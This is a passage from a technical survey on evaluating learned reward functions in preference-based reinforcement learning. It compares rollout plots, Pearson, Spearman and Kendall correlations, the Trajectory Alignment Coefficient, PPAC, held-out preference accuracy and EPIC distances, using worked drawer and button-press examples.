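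Rollouts that fail partway are often the informative ones. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the *RL-VLM-F* method on Drawer Open with random starting positions and a visible arm. The resulting policy found the handle but didn't pull the drawer open. Its true return was still fairly good because the true reward has a term for being near the handle. Plotting such a rollout beside a successful one, on the same scale, would show whether the learned reward was any higher for an open drawer than for a hand on the handle.

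Even a varied set of rollouts can miss a rare error. If a learned reward has a false peak in one rollout out of ten, a single randomly chosen rollout has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that every rollout misses it falls to 35% with ten independent rollouts and about 4% with thirty. These figures are too optimistic if researchers choose the rollouts after seeing the curves. Fixing a rule beforehand is better, such as plotting the rollouts with the lowest, median and highest true return.

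Averaging several reward models can hide errors too. The curves in *RL-VLM-F* are averages over three models trained with different random seeds. If one model's output spikes to 0.9 while the other two stay at zero, the average rises only to 0.3, but an agent trained on the first model alone would receive the full 0.9.

### Button Press with a language model as teacher

Tu and colleagues plotted a good and a bad rollout to check their method, RL-SaLLM-F. It replaces PEBBLE's scripted teacher with a large language model, GPT-4o-mini, which receives each segment as a list of coordinates for the gripper, the object and the target. The program prompts the language model twice for each preference, with the segments in opposite order, and discards the pair if the answers conflict. It then prompts the language model to write an imaginary segment that achieves the goal better than the preferred one,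 and adds the two as another labelled pair. The imaginary segment doesn't have to be physically possible. The reward model has the same design as PEBBLE's.

In the expert trajectory, the arm moves straight to the button, presses it and stays still. In the suboptimal one, it wanders for a while and presses the button, then moves off so that the button springs back. The second rollout is a good choice because the arm succeeds and then undoes its success. A learned reward that only rises with time, or only responds to the button having been touched, should therefore be wrong near the end.

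Tu and colleagues compared the normalised true reward with four learned rewards, from PEBBLE, RL-SaLLM-F and two *ablations* (versions of RL-SaLLM-F with a component removed). PEBBLE's labels came from the true reward, so its learned reward followed a very similar trend, as expected. RL-SaLLM-F followed the true reward less closely than PEBBLE but more closely than the ablations, especially on the suboptimal trajectory. The ablation trained only on pairs with imaginary segments had an unexpected peak at step 146. The ablation without imaginary segments kept its reward high from step 130 to step 145. Tu and colleagues suspect that the language model's weak understanding of fine detail distorted the imaginary segments and caused labelling errors.

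A peak like the one at step 146 is easy to see in a plot but can be hidden by averaging over the episode. It could matter a great deal if the agent can return to that state and stay there, but the plot can't show whether this is possible.

RL-SaLLM-F succeeded more often than PEBBLE, even though PEBBLE's learned reward was closer to the true one. Tu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's reward may be a worse guide to the task than the language model's judgement of whether the goal is being met, or that the imaginary segments may have made the reward model's training more stable.

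The paper's other results count somewhat against the first explanation. On Button Press, SAC trained directly on the true reward had about the same success rate as RL-SaLLM-F. If the true reward were a poor guide, SAC should have suffered too. Instability during training seems more likely to explain the difference, and a plot from one checkpoint would not show it. The policy trains on many reward models in succession, and a late one can match the true reward after earlier ones have taught the policy bad behavior. Plotting the same two trajectories at several checkpoints would test this.

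### Rewards learned from whole episodes

In PEBBLE and RL-SaLLM-F, the teacher judges clips of 10 steps. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, had the teacher score each full episode from 0 to 10, so the labels contain no direct information about which steps were good. Their scripted teacher computes the score from the episode's true return. The method converts score differences into preferences and fits a reward network to them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

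Liu and colleagues trained SAC on the true reward to collect trajectories of varying quality, then compared each episode's true return with its learned return. On Button Press, with a reward learned from 500 scores, the two returns were strongly correlated. Their scales differed greatly, but this did not harm the policies.

The difference in scale comes from how the method makes its labels. It converts a gap of 8 points between two scores into a preference of 99.5%, which the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the learned returns differ by about 5.3. The true returns could differ by more than 2,000 in a 300-step episode with rewards of up to 10 per step.

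Comparing returns reduces each episode to a single point, so one plot can cover hundreds of episodes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses this kind of plot for three simulated tasks, with the episodes from a single training run of each method. But the plot can't show when the reward arrives within an episode. In the five-step example, the true return is 18. A learned reward of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 also adds up to 18, although it is highest before the arm has moved.

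For this reason, the second check by Liu and colleagues is more demanding. They plotted the learned and true rewards within single episodes, using suboptimal trajectories whose reward was sometimes high and sometimes low, and found the two well aligned. This is encouraging because the network had to infer each step's reward from episode scores alone.

To draw the curves on the same scale, they multiplied the learned reward by a coefficient chosen by hand. Unlike min-max scaling, multiplication can't shift a curve up or down, so it couldn't align the curves in the five-step example, where the learned reward is negative at the first three steps and the true reward never is. A good match after multiplication alone is therefore stronger evidence than a match after min-max scaling. But someone choosing the coefficient by hand can pick the value that makes the curves look closest.

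### A reward learned from ranked images

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) plotted a learned reward for a random policy and an expert policy. Their model takes two camera images and a written instruction and outputs a single number. They trained it on pairs of moments from 24 simulated tasks, with each pair labelled by which moment had the higher true reward. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but it compares single moments instead of rewards summed over segments. Error-free labels on single moments determine only the order of the rewards, so a bend in the learned curve is not a fault here as long as the order is right.

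Random rollouts are a hard test because the true reward stays low throughout, and the model has to order moments that differ very little. Krack and colleagues found much lower rank correlations on random rollouts than on expert ones. They point out that random rollouts are crucial for training from scratch, since an untrained policy acts at random. Min-max scaling is especially risky here because it would stretch these tiny differences to the full height of the plot.

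The random rollout came from a task in the training set, pressing a button from above. The expert rollout came from closing a drawer, which was not in the training set, although opening a drawer was. (The task is labeled door-close in the figure's caption, but the description is of a drawer.) The true reward for closing the drawer is mostly binary and stays close to zero until the drawer shuts. The learned reward started fairly high, fell as the arm moved away from the drawer and peaked when the arm closed it.

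The two curves clearly differ in shape, but the dip in the learned reward may be reasonable, because the arm was moving away from the drawer. Krack and colleagues note that a reward model trained on the order of frames in this expert's demonstrations would encourage the detour. The true reward barely changes until the drawer closes, so it can't show whether the learned reward is right before then. The two plots are also hard to compare with each other. One shows a random policy on a familiar task and the other an expert policy on a new task, so a difference between them could come from the policy or the task.

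Krack and colleagues trained policies with a binary reward for success and used the model's output as the potential in potential shaping, rather than as the reward itself. The agent therefore also received a bonus for each change in the output. If the five learned rewards in the drawer example were potentials, the bonuses would be about 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, ignoring discounting. For a model used this way, the plot should show these changes next to the output, because the agent gets almost no bonus where the curve is high but level.

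## Measuring agreement with correlations and rankings

A plot shows where two rewards disagree in one rollout, but it is a poor way to compare ten reward models on hundreds of rollouts. Researchers usually summarise the agreement as a correlation coefficient instead. The result depends on which coefficient they use and often even more on the behaviour in the rollouts.

### Three coefficients

*Pearson's correlation* measures how close the points come to a rising straight line when the learned reward is plotted against the true one. For true rewards $x_i$ and learned rewards $y_i$ with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

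$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. Adding a constant to either reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change $r$, so the two rewards don't need a common scale. In the five-step drawer example, $r$ is 0.96 rather than 1 because the true reward climbs steeply at the end and the learned reward doesn't.

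*Spearman's correlation* replaces each value with its rank and applies the same formula to the ranks. If there are no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of step $i$, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*Kendall's tau* looks at pairs. A pair of steps is *concordant* if both rewards put the same step higher and *discordant* if they disagree. The version called tau-b also allows for ties:

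$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the learned reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the true reward. The formula excludes pairs tied in both. Without ties, tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. Both rewards rise at every step of the drawer example, so Spearman's correlation and tau are both 1.

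A perfect rank correlation over steps does not rule out errors. For example, the squared reward discussed earlier kept every step in order but reversed a preference between two segments.

Rank correlations can also understate agreement. Suppose the arm opens the drawer during the first 100 steps of an episode and holds it open for the other 400. Both rewards rise together during the pull, then vary independently by tiny amounts around their maximum. Pearson's correlation is close to 1, but Spearman's is only about 0.49 and tau about 0.36, because 64% of all pairs lie within the hold, where the order is random. Rounding away the tiny variations turns these pairs into ties in both rewards, and tau-b rises to 1.

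### Steps, rollouts and returns

A researcher can pool the steps of all rollouts and compute one correlation, compute a correlation within each rollout and average the results, or add up each rollout's rewards and compare only the returns. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions, even with two rollouts of three steps each:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) | (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 2) |
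| Learned rewards | (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) | (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) |
| Pearson, all steps pooled | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Pearson within each rollout | −1 | 1 |
| True returns | 3 and 33 | 3 and 3 |
| Learned returns | 3 and 33 | 3 and 33 |

In case A, the learned reward falls whenever the true reward rises within a rollout. The pooled correlation is still 0.95, because the gap between the two rollouts is much larger than the changes within them. Each rollout's learned return also equals its true return. But if an agent maximizing the learned reward could stay at any step of the second rollout, it would choose the first step, where the learned reward is 12 and the true reward is only 10, over the last step, where the true reward is 12.

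Switching to a rank correlation has limited benefit. Pooled tau is only 0.2 in case A because there are so few rollouts. With twenty such rollouts at well-separated levels, nearly all pairs would come from different rollouts, and tau would be 0.93.

In case B, the learned reward has the right shape in both rollouts but is 10 too high throughout the second. A reward model might make this error if it responded to the drawer's starting position. The agent can't choose the starting position, so the error would do little harm. If the extra 10 instead came from something the agent controls, such as the posture of its arm, training would encourage that posture.

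Adikari and colleagues measured all three levels in a version of Meta-World's drawer-closing task with two teachers who have conflicting aims. They compared LEMUR with PbMORL, a method designed for a single consistent teacher, and FPbRL, which trains one policy and gives the most weight to whichever aim is doing worst. The scores are averages over the two teachers:

| | LEMUR | PbMORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
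| Spearman, steps pooled | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Pearson, steps pooled | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Pearson within trajectories | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Kendall's tau between returns | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.17 |

(The paper also labels its Pearson scores "Value-Order Correlation", a name that work on video models uses for something else.)

LEMUR has a large lead when the steps are pooled, but none within trajectories. Its reward model therefore seems better at distinguishing rollouts than at tracking progress during an episode. All three methods would probably look about equally poor in a plot of the learned and true rewards along a rollout.

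The tau scores are also less precise than they look. LEMUR trains six policies, so one return from each would give only 15 pairs, and a tau of 0.36 would mean that about ten of those pairs were in the right order.

LEMUR's lead didn't carry over to the policies either. Adikari and colleagues scored each method's set of policies by *hypervolume*, which is larger when the policies earn high returns and cover a wide range of trade-offs between the aims. LEMUR scored 2.4 million, compared with 3.0 million for PbMORL and 2.9 million for FPbRL. The standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 2.3 million, so no method was clearly better than the others.

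On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, FPbRL's pooled Spearman correlation was 0.65 and LEMUR's was 0.95, but their tau scores for returns were almost equal, at 0.93 and 0.91. FPbRL's reward model ranked whole behaviours about as well as LEMUR's, despite being much less accurate on individual steps. Adikari and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure for this reason.

### Where the misordered pair is

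Even at the level of returns, the same score can describe a harmless error or a costly one. Suppose an agent can choose among four behaviours with true returns of 10, 8, 5 and 1, and consider two learned rewards that each get one pair wrong:

| | Returns | Pearson | Spearman | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10, 8, 5, 1 | | | |
| Learned reward with the best two swapped | 6, 7, 3, 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
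| Learned reward with the worst two swapped | 7, 6, 2, 3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If the learned reward swaps the best two behaviours, optimisation picks the second-best and loses a fifth of the achievable return, but if it swaps the worst two, optimisation still picks the best. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau are the same in both cases, and Pearson's correlation is higher for swapping the best two, even though only that swap reduces the return.

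Optimisation depends mostly on the top of the ranking, but the coefficients weight all parts of it in ways that have little to do with optimisation. It therefore helps to report, along with the correlation, the true return of the rollout that the learned reward ranks first, which here is 8 out of a possible 10.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses Kendall's tau-b to measure how well a reward function matches a person's judgement. Its *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) compares the person's ranking of some trajectories with the ranking by discounted return under the reward function. In the formula for tau-b, $X$ counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y$ counts those that only the person ties. The person's ranking can be incomplete, in which case TAC uses only the pairs the person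 has compared. TAC does not need the true reward, but in a benchmark the true reward can supply the ranking instead of a person.

A tie lowers TAC less than a misordered pair does. Suppose a person ranks four rollouts without ties, placing two successes above two failures, and a reward function gives both successes the same return and both failures the same lower return. Four pairs are concordant and two are tied, so TAC is $4/\sqrt{6 \times 4} \approx 0.82$. If the reward function had misordered the two tied pairs instead, TAC would be 0.33. If it had given all four rollouts the same return, TAC would be undefined, because the formula would give 0/0.

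TAC can also compare probability distributions over trajectories, so it can capture attitudes to risk. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. Most people would presumably prefer the parked car. One of the six pairs is therefore discordant, and TAC is 0.67, as in both cases above. This swap is in the middle of the ranking, so it does no harm if the car can always drive safely. If the car can only park or take the risk, the reward function leads it to make the wrong choice.

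Positive rescaling doesn't affect TAC, and neither does potential shaping if the episodes never end and the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. TAC does depend on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps of a 500-step episode carry 64% of the total weight, so a learned reward that fails only late in the episode may still get a good score. In LEMUR's drawer-closing experiment, Adikari and colleagues computed TAC the same way as their tau score, except with discounted returns, and FPbRL's score changed from −0.17 on tau to 0.17 on TAC.

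To test whether TAC is useful in practice, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The task was a 4×4 grid world in which an agent has to eat to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and picked the reward function that fitted it better. The ranking was presented as an expert's but was actually based on the number of steps without hunger.

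Without TAC, participants chose the reward function that trained the better policy 65% of the time. With TAC, they did so 93% of the time, or 95% if they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also reported less mental workload with TAC. They were faster on average, but not significantly, and the measured times exclude ranking the trajectories.

The reward function with the higher TAC probably produced the better policy in nearly all these pairs, since participants could simply have picked the function with the higher score. This is encouraging, but the grid is tiny and the trajectories were deliberately varied, coming from agents partly trained on different reward functions. Scores based on 12 of these trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

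### Training on the ranking itself

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. All eleven could see the returns of both trajectories in each labelled pair, and six also saw TAC after every change.

Agents trained on those six participants' final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was significant in a one-sided test ($p = 0.042$), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 changes per participant with TAC and 50 without.

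The researchers therefore also tried to learn the reward by maximising TAC directly. A small change to the reward model usually leaves every pair in the same order, so TAC has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count of pairs with a smooth function:

$$\tilde\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_k^{(1)} - G_k^{(2)})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = 1 - \tilde\sigma_{\text{TAC}}$$

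$G_k^{(1)}$ and $G_k^{(2)}$ are the learned returns of the two trajectories in pair $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if the teacher prefers the first and −1 if the second. As $\alpha$ grows, each term approaches 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one, so the average approaches TAC.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly in how it treats confident errors. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. If the learned returns differ by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the gradient with respect to that difference is 0.62 for cross-entropy and 0.79 for Soft-TAC. If they differ by 5 in the wrong direction, the gradients are 0.99 and 0.0002, so the pair still has a strong effect on training with cross-entropy but almost none with Soft-TAC. Ignoring the pair is sensible if its label is wrong. But if the label is right, Soft-TAC will be slow to correct a serious mistake in the reward model.

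In the experiments with human labels, Soft-TAC showed at most a modest advantage over cross-entropy. Policies trained on Soft-TAC's reward models landed 70% of the time on Lunar Lander, against 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference wasn't significant. The differences on Hopper and Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, weren't significant either. On Hopper, policies trained on either learned reward scored about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the environment's own reward.

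Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with labels based on lap times. It reduced the average lap time from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. Training adjusted only the weight for progress along the track, which settled at 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with cross-entropy. Muslimani and colleagues explain that, under cross-entropy, the gradients from misclassified pairs cancelled those from correctly classified pairs, so the weight stopped growing.

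*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* presents R4, a method that learns a reward from a teacher's ratings of trajectories, using a loss closely related to Spearman's correlation. R4 draws one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by learned return with a smooth approximation to sorting, and minimises the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. For example, if the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is 2/3. Spearman's $\rho$, which is 0.5 here, is calculated from the same squared differences, so reducing the loss raises $\rho$.

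A method that trains on rank agreement should score well on its training trajectories, so a later check with TAC or Spearman's correlation is informative only if it uses new trajectories.

### Choosing the trajectories

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that TAC is too coarse because it relies on pairwise comparisons. They tested it on a grid task, in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. For each task they built five reward functions, ordered from best to worst by design, and scored them with TAC and with their own measure, the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC):

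| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC gives a perfect score even to the reward with a large bonus for the wrong goal, probably because of how the trajectories were chosen rather than because they were compared in pairs. In every pair, one trajectory came from a fully trained agent and the other from the same agent midway through training. Any reward function that favours the fully trained agent's behaviour gets a perfect score, so the 50 pairs on HalfCheetah nearly repeat a single comparison. This would also explain why the uninformative rewards score −1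 rather than about 0. On the grid task, for example, the trained agent reaches the goal sooner, so a positive constant reward gives it a lower return.

A ranking of 20 policies contains 190 pairs, and Kendall's tau over those pairs would register the same disorder that PPAC does. Muslimani and colleagues had already warned that trajectories from a limited region may not reveal errors elsewhere, and advised using qualitatively different behaviours. PPAC is nevertheless useful for someone who has only good and bad examples, because it generates the behaviour in between:

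1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate $Q^E(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it in small steps by raising the probability of actions that are better than its average action, as judged by $Q^E$: $$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big[Q^E(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}Q^E(s,a')\big]\Big)$$
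4. Keep a number of policies that are about evenly spaced in estimated value (5 for the grid task and 20 for HalfCheetah). In theory, each is better than the one before.
5. Run each policy from the same starting states as the labelled trajectories, and rank the policies by their average return under the reward function being tested.
6. Compute Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were generated, and average it over the starting states.

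The score depends heavily on how the policies are generated. When Wang and colleagues replaced their policies with checkpoints from a different imitation algorithm, the large-bonus reward on HalfCheetah scored 0.95 instead of 0.52. The coefficient was the same, but the new policies differed too little in value to reveal the reward's fault.

PPAC assumes that all preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy. Labels collected during PEBBLE's training don't satisfy this assumption, since the preferred clip is often just the less bad of two failures. Wang and colleagues also note that the estimate of $Q^E$ becomes unreliable when data is scarce, and that a high score is reassuring only for behaviour the trajectories cover. Their ordering of the five rewards is also an assumption. A small bonus might not change the best policy, in which case a score of 0.64 would be too low.

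*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports results that allow a more informative comparison, between TAC and the policies that the learned rewards produce. For three simulated walking and balancing tasks, the table shows each learned reward's TAC with the environment's reward, followed by the policy's final true return. R4 and RbRL learn from ratings, and the other three methods learn from comparisons.

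| Method | Walker walk | Cheetah run | Humanoid stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 / 737 | 0.60 / 748 | 0.63 / 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 / 627 | 0.81 / 502 | 0.15 / 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 / 367 | 0.84 / 496 | 0.16 / 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 / 246 | 0.88 / 464 | 0.35 / 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 / 77 | 0.02 / 111 | −0.01 / 5 |

On the walker task, TAC ranks the five methods in the same order as their returns. On the humanoid task, it correctly identifies R4 as the only method that learned to stand. But on the cheetah task, it reverses the order of the top four. The returns of QPA, SURF and PEBBLE are too close for their order to mean much, but R4's lead over them is statistically significant, and its TAC is the lowest of the four.

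One likely explanation is that TAC was computed on the trajectories encountered during training. If each method was scored on its own trajectories, the five scores were measured on different sets. A method that learns quickly produces many good trajectories with similar returns, which are harder to rank than the wide range produced by a method that improves slowly. The choice of trajectories can change the score a lot. For example, the learned reward above that swapped the best two behaviours had a tau of 0.67 over all four, but would have a tau of −1 over the best two alone.

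Using the same trajectories for every reward function avoids this problem. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) computed TAC on 500 trajectories from successive checkpoints of a policy trained on the true reward. Such a set should range from poor to good behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the reward being tested. However, training on the true reward doesn't teach a policy to exploit errors in a learned one, so the set may leave out the behaviour that a bad learned reward would encourage.

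### Preference accuracy

The simplest ranking measure needs no trajectories beyond those the teacher has already labelled. The researcher keeps some labelled pairs out of training and counts how often the learned reward gives the preferred segment the higher sum. This share is the *held-out preference accuracy*. If there are no ties, it contains the same information as TAC on the same pairs, because

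$$\text{TAC} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

An accuracy of 90% therefore corresponds to a TAC of 0.8. The reward with the large bonus for the wrong goal had a TAC of 1 in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, so its accuracy on those pairs would have been 100%.

High accuracy is often less impressive than it sounds because most random pairs are easy to rank. Suppose the arm is away from the drawer in 50% of the segments, its gripper rests on the handle in 45%, and the drawer is open in 5%. The teacher prefers an open drawer to a gripper on the handle, and prefers either to an arm away from the drawer. Among pairs of segments from different stages, only about 8% compare a gripper on the handle with an open drawer. A learned reward that gets all of these wrong still has an accuracy of 92%, yet an agent trained on it would hold the handle and never pull. Reporting accuracy separately for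 each combination of stages would expose the error, since it would be 0% for these pairs, which matter most.

The test pairs may also be too similar to the training pairs. Two clips that start a few steps apart in the same rollout are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the reward model has in effect been trained on the test clip. Keeping entire rollouts out of training avoids this, but it doesn't test the reward model on behaviour that only a later policy will produce.

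Low accuracy can be misleading too. If a scripted teacher flips 10% of its labels, even the true reward agrees with only about 90% of them. In a benchmark, researchers can avoid this by checking predictions against sums of the true reward instead of the teacher's labels. The choice of test pairs can also lower accuracy. PEBBLE prioritizes pairs on which the reward model's prediction is close to fifty-fifty. If the test pairs come from those queries, they are unusually hard, and a good reward model may score much lower on them than on random pairs.

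Accuracy also ignores how large the differences in reward are, so the nearly flat learned reward from the plotting example would score as well as the steeper one with the same shape. The cross-entropy loss on the same held-out pairs depends on the size of these differences. With error-free labels, the loss for comparing an open drawer with an arm at its starting position is almost zero under the steep reward. Under the flat one it is 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair.

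## Distances that ignore differences which leave the best policy unchanged

A correlation over steps is low when two rewards differ by potential shaping, even though shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Take the five-step drawer episode again. It passes through six states, counting the one in which it ends. Suppose their potentials are 0, 6, 10, 10, 5 and 0. Without discounting, shaping adds the change in potential to each step's reward:

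| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | −5 | 5 |

Both rewards add up to 18. If every episode starts and ends at a potential of zero, every policy has the same return under both rewards, so the best policies are the same. But the Pearson correlation between the two columns is −0.14, and a plot would show one reward falling for most of the episode while the other rises.

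With PEBBLE's short segments, such a curve would still be a fitting error. But when labels compare whole episodes, or come from people who judge by regret, a researcher needs a measure that removes the shaping before comparing the rewards.

### Removing the shaping with EPIC

The best-known measure of this kind is *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the rollout method. Its first stage, *canonicalisation*, converts a reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

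$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, and $A$ is a random action. The three averages are the mean reward for leaving $s'$, the mean reward for leaving $s$, and the mean reward over all transitions.

Each average cancels one effect of shaping. A higher potential at $s$ lowers both the step's reward and the mean reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that mean. A higher potential at $s'$ raises the step's reward and lowers the mean reward for leaving $s'$, which the formula adds. The last average removes any constant and the shaping terms that remain after the first two.

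For the first step of the drawer episode, we set $\gamma = 1$ and draw the random states uniformly from the six. We assume that the true reward depends only on the state the arm is leaving, and that the end state is worth 0.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of step 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Plus mean reward for leaving the second state | 1 | 0.17 |
| Minus mean reward for leaving the first state | 0 | 5.17 |
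| Minus mean reward over all transitions | 3 | 3 |
| Canonical reward | −2 | −2 |

The two rewards also agree on the other four steps, and both become −2, −1, 2, 7 and −3. These values aren't useful for plotting because they resemble neither of the original curves. In this example, each value is 3 less than the true reward of the state the step leads to.

The averages include transitions that never occur in the rollout, so they can't be calculated from the rollout alone. Suppose a reward model's output depends only on the state the arm is leaving, and is 6, 5, 2, 0 and 5 for the five states and 0 for the end state. Along this rollout, its curve is identical to that of the shaped reward. But the model also gives a reward of 6 per step for staying at the starting position, whereas the shaped reward gives 0. An agent trained on the model would earn 30 by never moving and only 18 by opening the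 drawer. The EPIC distance from the true reward is 0 for the shaped reward and 0.55 for the model.

### Reading the scale

In the second stage, EPIC computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The correlation is computed over transitions from a *coverage distribution* chosen by the researcher, such as the transitions a random policy produces. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the Pearson correlation. Without canonicalisation, the distance between the true and shaped rewards in the first table would be 0.76.

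The scale is easy to misread because it isn't linear:

| Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 0.707 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |

A learned reward that is uncorrelated with the true reward has a distance of 0.707, not 1, and a higher distance means that the two tend to move in opposite directions. A distance of 0.49 is therefore much worse than "about half right". Halving the distance shrinks the gap between the correlation and 1 to a quarter of its previous size.

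The square root makes the measure obey the triangle inequality, so if one reward is within 0.05 of a second, and the second is within 0.10 of a third, then the first is within 0.15 of the third. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this when the true reward takes a lot of computation. A benchmark's designers could fit a substitute once that needs less computation, then compare every learned reward with it, knowing how large the resulting error can be.

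In a continuous task nobody can average over all states, so the researcher samples. One batch holds $N_V$ transitions from the coverage distribution, and another holds $N_M$ pairs of a state $x$ and an action $u$:

$$\hat C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{N_M}\sum_{(x,u)} R(s',u,x) - \frac{1}{N_M}\sum_{(x,u)} R(s,u,x) - \frac{\gamma}{N_M^2}\sum_{(x,\cdot)}\sum_{(x',u)} R(x,u,x')$$

With 1,000 items in each batch, every sum needs about a million reward evaluations, which takes little compute for a small network. Gleave and colleagues got a low-precision estimate in 17 seconds on a simple task in which a point moves along a line.

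Another way to compare two rewards is to take the Pearson distance between the episode returns they give. On the same task, this distance was 0.56 for a pair of equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each return, and the starting position was random, so the returns shifted by different amounts from episode to episode. In the drawer example the starting potential is always zero, so comparing returns would have worked.

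### How much the coverage distribution matters

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the result of training in PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on true reward values, one from preferences, and two with different versions of AIRL, a method that learns from demonstrations. They designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make EPIC's prediction fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal.

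| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The three middle columns give the EPIC distance from the true reward, computed on transitions from a random policy, an expert, or both. The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column, and policies trained on the two closest to the true reward were far better than those trained on the other two. The same pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Since no learned reward had a distance between 0.1 and 0.4, the results don't show how large the distance can be before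 training produces a poor policy.

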